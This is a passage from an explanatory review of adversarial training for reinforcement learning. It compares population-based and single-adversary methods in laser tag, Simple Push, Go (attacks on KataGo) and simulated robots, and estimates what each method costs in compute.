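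Exploitability doesn't distinguish a strong chess program with one losing line from a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it succeeds.

Czempin and Gleave (2022) use this kind of measure in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* to test agents trained against populations in two simple games. One is a zero-sum version of laser tag, in which a player loses a point whenever the other scores. In the other, Simple Push, a defender and an aggressor move around two landmarks, and only the defender knows which one is the target. The defender earns more when it is close to the target and the aggressor is far away, and the aggressor's reward is the negative of the defender's.

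The baseline is self-play, which trains an agent against a single learning opponent. In the population version, the agent faces n opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. As in RARL, the agent and its opponents take turns training. Every player trains for 25 million time steps, whereas RAP's adversaries share a fixed total number of steps.

Czempin and Gleave trained five agents for each setting and attacked each agent with three new adversaries trained for up to 50 million steps. In laser tag, an attack succeeds when the adversary outscores the agent. In Simple Push, it succeeds when the adversary earns more reward than the agent's training opponents did.

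In laser tag, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat a self-play agent, less than 60% of the agent's own training. They generally needed more steps to beat agents trained against larger populations, and almost twice as many for a population of 80 opponents as for self-play. The trend was noisy, and the gains shrank as the population grew.

The ranking changed as the adversaries trained longer. They eventually outscored the population-trained agents on average, while their average score against self-play agents fell after about 20 million steps. An earlier version of the paper concludes that self-play held up better against long attacks. The later version adds that the adversaries' training may have been less stable against self-play agents. An attacker could also stop training at 20 million steps and keep that adversary, so the later decline doesn't make a self-play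 agent safer. Comparing each adversary's best saved copy would show which kind of agent is more exploitable.

The result was clearer in Simple Push. A new defender trained against a self-play aggressor earned almost twice as much reward as the defender the aggressor had trained with. Aggressors trained against a population did about as well against new defenders as a self-play aggressor did against its original opponent. New defenders needed at least 25 million steps to gain an advantage, and it was still small after 50 million. Populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 worked about equally well. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of high-level strategies, while laser tag allows more variation.

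No attack worked in Simple Push until Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which each player can send one of 50 messages. The messages don't affect movement or rewards, and an ideal agent would ignore them, but an adversary can use them to confuse an imperfect one. A population of two may have been enough mainly because it taught the aggressor to ignore the messages.

With n opponents, the total training experience is n + 1 times the agent's own, so the laser tag agents with 80 opponents used 81 times as much experience to roughly double the attacker's work. Czempin and Gleave didn't give self-play the same total, arguing that extra self-play usually achieves little once an agent has converged. They also tested only one method of attack and acknowledge that a stronger one might defeat their agents. It is an open question how large a population more complex games would need, although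 they expect population size to depend more on the number of distinct strategies than on the number of possible states.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense in Go

The board game Go is a much larger test. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. The adversary lures KataGo into surrounding a small group with a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits*, a measure of how much the program searches before each move.

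In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested several defenses by training new attackers against the defended programs. KataGo's developer had already added hand-written positions based on the ring attack to its training. The December 2023 version resisted the original adversary but lost to two new ones. After the developer added positions from those attacks too, one attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%, but another new attacker soon beat the updated program.

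Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of a more systematic defense. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the program and trained the next adversary against it. Games from earlier rounds stayed in the training data, so the final program learned from nine successive adversaries.

That program reliably beat all nine when it had enough search, but it lost to new attackers, as the table shows. The table gives each attacker's total training compute as a percentage of the program's.

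| Program | New attacker | Training compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Attack that tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Next adversary in the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
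| After nine rounds | Separate attacker, from an early starting point | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | Separate attacker, from the original ring attacker | 9% | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

The defense did help against the two separate attackers, which almost always lost once the defended program searched more. It also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended KataGo from which training started won 66% of its games against the defended program.

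The series also shows that a program can look robust because its attacker is weak. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained did poorly against their target programs, but the ninth beat all of those programs, even at high search. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. A flat learning curve doesn't rule out later success either, since the original ring attacker made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search.

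The order of training mattered too. When Tseng and colleagues moved one adversary straight to an opponent with 64 visits, it won 3% of games and showed no sign of improving. It learned better after they restarted it against the same program with four visits and gradually increased the number. Someone testing a robot might similarly train the adversary against an early copy of the agent first and work up to the finished one.

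All the adversaries in the nine rounds used some form of ring attack. The stones inside the ring varied, and although a human who understood one version could defend against the rest, the program had to learn each one separately. Training against these nine successive adversaries therefore provided much less variety than training against nine different kinds of attack. Tseng and colleagues recommend training on a larger and more varied set of attacks, and name PSRO as another promising approach. Their Go experiments didn't test RAP's form of population, in which several adversaries learn side by side.

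### From games to bounded disturbances

A disturbance adversary has fewer options than a player in a game, and Czempin and Gleave suggest that this may be why RAP gained little from larger populations. They failed to find an attack in Simple Push without the message channel, which fits that view.

A small set of actions still leaves room for many attacks, because the adversary acts at every step of a long episode. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because its rules limit an attacker's moves, yet their defenses failed. The cap on the adversary's strength is a more important difference from Go. One blunder can lose a game of Go, but a weak push may not topple a robot even at the worst moment. With a low enough cap, even a perfect adversary would do little harm. The cap may have to be very low, though, since control of 1% of the commands was enough to ruin the simulated quadcopter's flight.

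The Go results may be too encouraging for robotics in one respect. The defended programs did best when they searched thousands of positions before each move, and Tseng and colleagues found that the programs could always be beaten when limited to one visit per move, which is effectively no search. A robot controller trained with PPO also has no search to correct mistakes, because it computes each action in a single pass through its network.

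The direct evidence comes from the robot experiments described above. GRAD did better than competing methods against new adversaries, but the scores of Dong and colleagues' population-trained agents still fell a great deal against such adversaries, especially on the HalfCheetah. Dong and colleagues also report averages over their adversaries, so the strongest one probably did more damage than those averages show.

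## How many adversaries are needed, and what do they cost?

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* tests the effect of population size on the Hopper. RAP's developers trained ten agents for each number of adversaries and ran them on the holdout tests. Average reward rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined. The developers stopped at eleven adversaries because their machines ran out of memory.

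Agents trained against five adversaries scored only 2% below the peak at three, and the graph has no error bars. On HalfCheetah, five adversaries did better than three. Three is a reasonable starting point, but there is little evidence for it as a general rule.

### Smaller shares of experience

The developers had predicted such a limit. The adversaries in a population divide 100,000 time steps per round, whatever the population's size, so each adversary in a larger population has less data to learn from. Each also gets fewer weight adjustments, because PPO splits the data into batches, here of 640 steps, and adjusts the weights after each batch. The table gives the average share per adversary.

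| Adversaries | Steps each per round | Steps each over 700 rounds | Weight adjustments per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 70 million | 156 |
| 3 | 33,333 | 23.3 million | 52 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 14 million | 31 |
| 11 | about 9,100 | 6.4 million | 14 |

With eleven adversaries, each adversary's share is about nine full-length Hopper episodes. Because the program draws adversaries at random, the number would usually be between 4 and 15. The developers expected the agent to learn to exploit the mistakes of these undertrained adversaries, which wouldn't prepare it for stronger ones. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that this caused the decline.

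An experiment could test the explanation with little compute by training three adversaries as usual but letting each learn from only 9,100 of its 33,333 steps per round. If the agent then did as badly as one trained against eleven, the small shares would be enough to explain the decline. The opposite test, giving each of eleven adversaries 33,333 steps, would need about 367,000 steps per round and 257 million in total. To keep the comparison fair, the agent would still have to learn from only 100,000 steps per round.

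In Czempin and Gleave's laser tag experiments, the gains shrank even though the shares didn't, so a shortage of data can't be the only reason for diminishing returns, at least in that game.

### Four kinds of cost

A larger population can require more simulation, more computation to update the networks, more memory and more tuning. RAP keeps the amount of simulation constant by fixing the total number of steps, which the adversaries share. Giving each of eleven adversaries as many steps as a single adversary would get requires eleven times as much simulation.

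The computation needed to update the networks also stays roughly constant, because in each round the agent learns from 100,000 steps and the adversaries together learn from the same 100,000 steps, however many adversaries there are. Adding the first adversary therefore roughly doubles this computation, while adding ten more increases it by almost nothing.

The RAP paper claims that a population takes no more time to run than a single adversary, because the program can batch the calculations for all the adversaries. Processors handle one large calculation faster than many small ones that add up to the same amount of arithmetic, so running the networks one after another would take longer.

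The claim is plausible, but the paper gives no separate timings to support it. It lists eight hours for every hyperparameter search, whether the agents had five adversaries or none. Training without an adversary should take noticeably less computation, so these figures look like rounded estimates.

Only memory use grows with every adversary, and memory limits stopped the Hopper test at eleven. The paper doesn't explain what filled the memory. The weights are an unlikely cause, since a network with 130,000 weights takes only about half a megabyte. Parallel training programs often keep a copy of every network in each worker process, along with the data for its updates, and that can take far more space. The limit of eleven probably reflects the software and machines of 2020, since Czempin and Gleave later trained populations of 80.

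Hyperparameter tuning is easy to overlook, but it accounts for 40% of the estimated cost of RAP's main experiments. RAP's developers estimate that these experiments, which cover five training methods on three robots, took about 22,000 CPU-hours and cost 180 dollars, assuming a cloud provider's spare capacity at about 30 cents per hour for each 36-processor machine. Someone who reused the published settings would pay about 100 dollars to train all 150 agents, or around 70 cents each. The estimate doesn't list the population-size test, so the full set of experiments cost more.

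### Extra episodes for worst-k training

The worst-k method of Dong and colleagues needs more simulation than RAP because it ranks all ten adversaries twice per round. Suppose each estimate uses four episodes. The two rankings then take 80 episodes, and the agent's update takes another 12, four against each of the worst three adversaries. Only 24 of these 92 episodes contribute to an update, 12 to the agent's and 12 from the first ranking to those of the three adversaries about to learn. The other 68 only help with the ranking. RAP could give its agent 12 episodes of practice by simulating only those 12, so worst-k training needs nearly eight times as much simulation for the same amount of practice.

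The listed batch size of 4,000 steps is too small to cover all this. Divided among 20 estimates, it would allow only 200 steps each, too few to reveal an adversary that topples the Hopper later in the episode. The ranking episodes are therefore probably run in addition to the batch. Even one full-length episode per estimate would add 20,000 steps per round, or 10 million over the 500 rounds, compared with the 2 million implied by the batch size. Dong and colleagues name the graphics card they used but give no training times.

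A designer could run fewer episodes by reusing some. If the agent learned from the second ranking's episodes against the worst three adversaries, the example would need 80 episodes instead of 92. Ranking the milder adversaries only every few rounds would save more episodes, but the designer might miss one that had become harmful again.

### Training in rounds

The compute needed for policy-space response oracles grows differently, because every round trains two new policies and enlarges the payoff table. Training compute grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the size of the table grows with the square of that number. Starting from one policy on each side, the table has 121 entries after ten rounds and 441 after twenty.

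If each entry takes 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, filling the table takes 2.4 million steps over ten rounds and 8.8 million over twenty. Liang and colleagues trained GRAD for 10 million steps on the Hopper. Ten rounds produce 20 new policies, so an equal split would give each policy 500,000 of those steps. More rounds would mean more varied opponents but less training for each. Liang and colleagues don't report the number of rounds or the number of episodes per entry, though they acknowledge that needing several rounds is a limitation when computing power is scarce.

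GRAD's reported training time on a single V100 graphics card was about 20 hours for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and about 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid, which had twice as many training steps. Both equal about 500,000 steps per hour. RAP's agents ran about 5.8 million steps per hour on six processors each.

That gap doesn't measure how much training time the rounds add. GRAD's networks are recurrent, so they train more slowly, and the listed steps may not include those used to fill the table. Liang and colleagues also give no training times for their baselines, so it is unclear how much longer GRAD takes than ordinary adversarial training on the same hardware.

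Training on the harder robots took so long that Liang and colleagues made their first choice of settings on the Inverted Pendulum, a much simpler balancing task. Settings chosen on one task may not suit another, and Tessler and colleagues suspected that this had affected their own pole-balancing results.

### Choosing the number automatically

A program could add members to the population until a measurement meets a stopping criterion, instead of trying several population sizes. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, use such a rule for a simulated drone that must reach a target while avoiding moving obstacles. Their method builds a set of agents, each trained with its own adversary, and switches between the agents during flight. This differs from training one agent against a population, but the rule addresses the similar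 question of how many agents to train.

The program starts with an adversary that contributes 10% of each command. After training, it calculates the entropy of the rewards, a measure of how unpredictable they are, for the early episodes, when the agent was exploring, and for the later ones, when it used what it had learned. If the difference between the two exceeds a threshold, the program keeps the agent, raises the adversary's share by 10 percentage points and trains another agent and adversary. Otherwise it stops. The idea is that a very strong adversary makes even a trained agent's rewards almost as unpredictable as those of an exploring one.

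Panda and Guo trained agents at shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the entropy difference fell steadily as the share rose. They didn't give the threshold or test whether three or five agents would have worked better than four. Their comparison of design choices varied only the rule for switching between agents.

Their other measurements suggest that four agents may have been more than necessary. The program estimates how much an attack changes each agent's predicted rewards and favors the agent with the smallest change when deciding which should fly. The agent trained at 30% had the smallest change at most attack strengths, and the one trained at 20% had the smallest at one. The other two may have added little, though only a test with fewer agents could confirm this.

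For a population of disturbance adversaries, the rule has a more basic weakness, because it depends on their strength rather than their variety. It could stop adding adversaries before including a south wind because the north winds were already strong, or keep adding stronger north winds from which the agent learns nothing new.

Shen and How's selection score and double oracle's stopping rule come closer to measuring whether adding another adversary is useful. Both require training new policies, which takes much more computation than calculating the entropy of rewards already recorded. An approximate version of double oracle can also stop too early if the new adversary is poorly trained.

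### Simulators that run on graphics cards

Some newer simulators use a graphics card to simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once. The experiments with RAP, worst-k training and GRAD all used versions of MuJoCo that run on ordinary processors. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the computing requirements for populations of disturbance adversaries on the newer simulators, so the likely effects can only be inferred from how the methods work.

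With 4,096 copies of the Hopper, the program would need only about 24 steps from each to collect 100,000. It could assign 512 copies to each of eight adversaries, so that each adversary got the same number of steps instead of a randomly drawn share. Collecting eight times as much data, to give each adversary a full 100,000 steps, would also become more practical. The program would still have to update the networks with all that data, so the updates and the card's memory could become the main limits.

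Worst-k training should benefit a great deal from parallel simulation, because a program can run all ten adversaries at once to rank them. Response-oracle methods would benefit less. Faster simulation shortens each round, but the standard version can't start the next round until it has trained the new policies, filled in the payoff table and solved for the new mixture.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

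To find out whether a population of adversaries is worth the resources it uses, researchers should compare it with a single adversary that has the same total budget. In RAP's experiments, both used the same amount of simulated experience, so extra experience can't explain RAP's gains on the Hopper. The comparisons for GRAD don't match budgets, and those for worst-k training may not either.

The training budget should include ranking episodes, payoff tables and tuning runs, and the baseline should get the same budget and use it sensibly. For example, if a population uses three times as many steps as a single adversary, fair baselines include a single-adversary agent trained on batches three times as large, or the best of three single-adversary agents, chosen on validation tasks.

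RAP's published scores can be used to estimate roughly how well the second rival, the best of three single-adversary agents, would perform. If the standard deviations describe differences between agents and the scores follow a bell curve, it would average about 1650 on Hopper test A. A typical agent trained against three adversaries scored 2210 with a third as much training. On HalfCheetah test G, the three-adversary agents scored about 100 points higher than the single-adversary agents on average, but the best of three single-adversary agents would average about 6040, or 150 points more than the three-adversary agents. Training more single-adversary agents is therefore unlikely to match the population's large gain on the Hopper, but it could match some of the smaller gains on the HalfCheetah.
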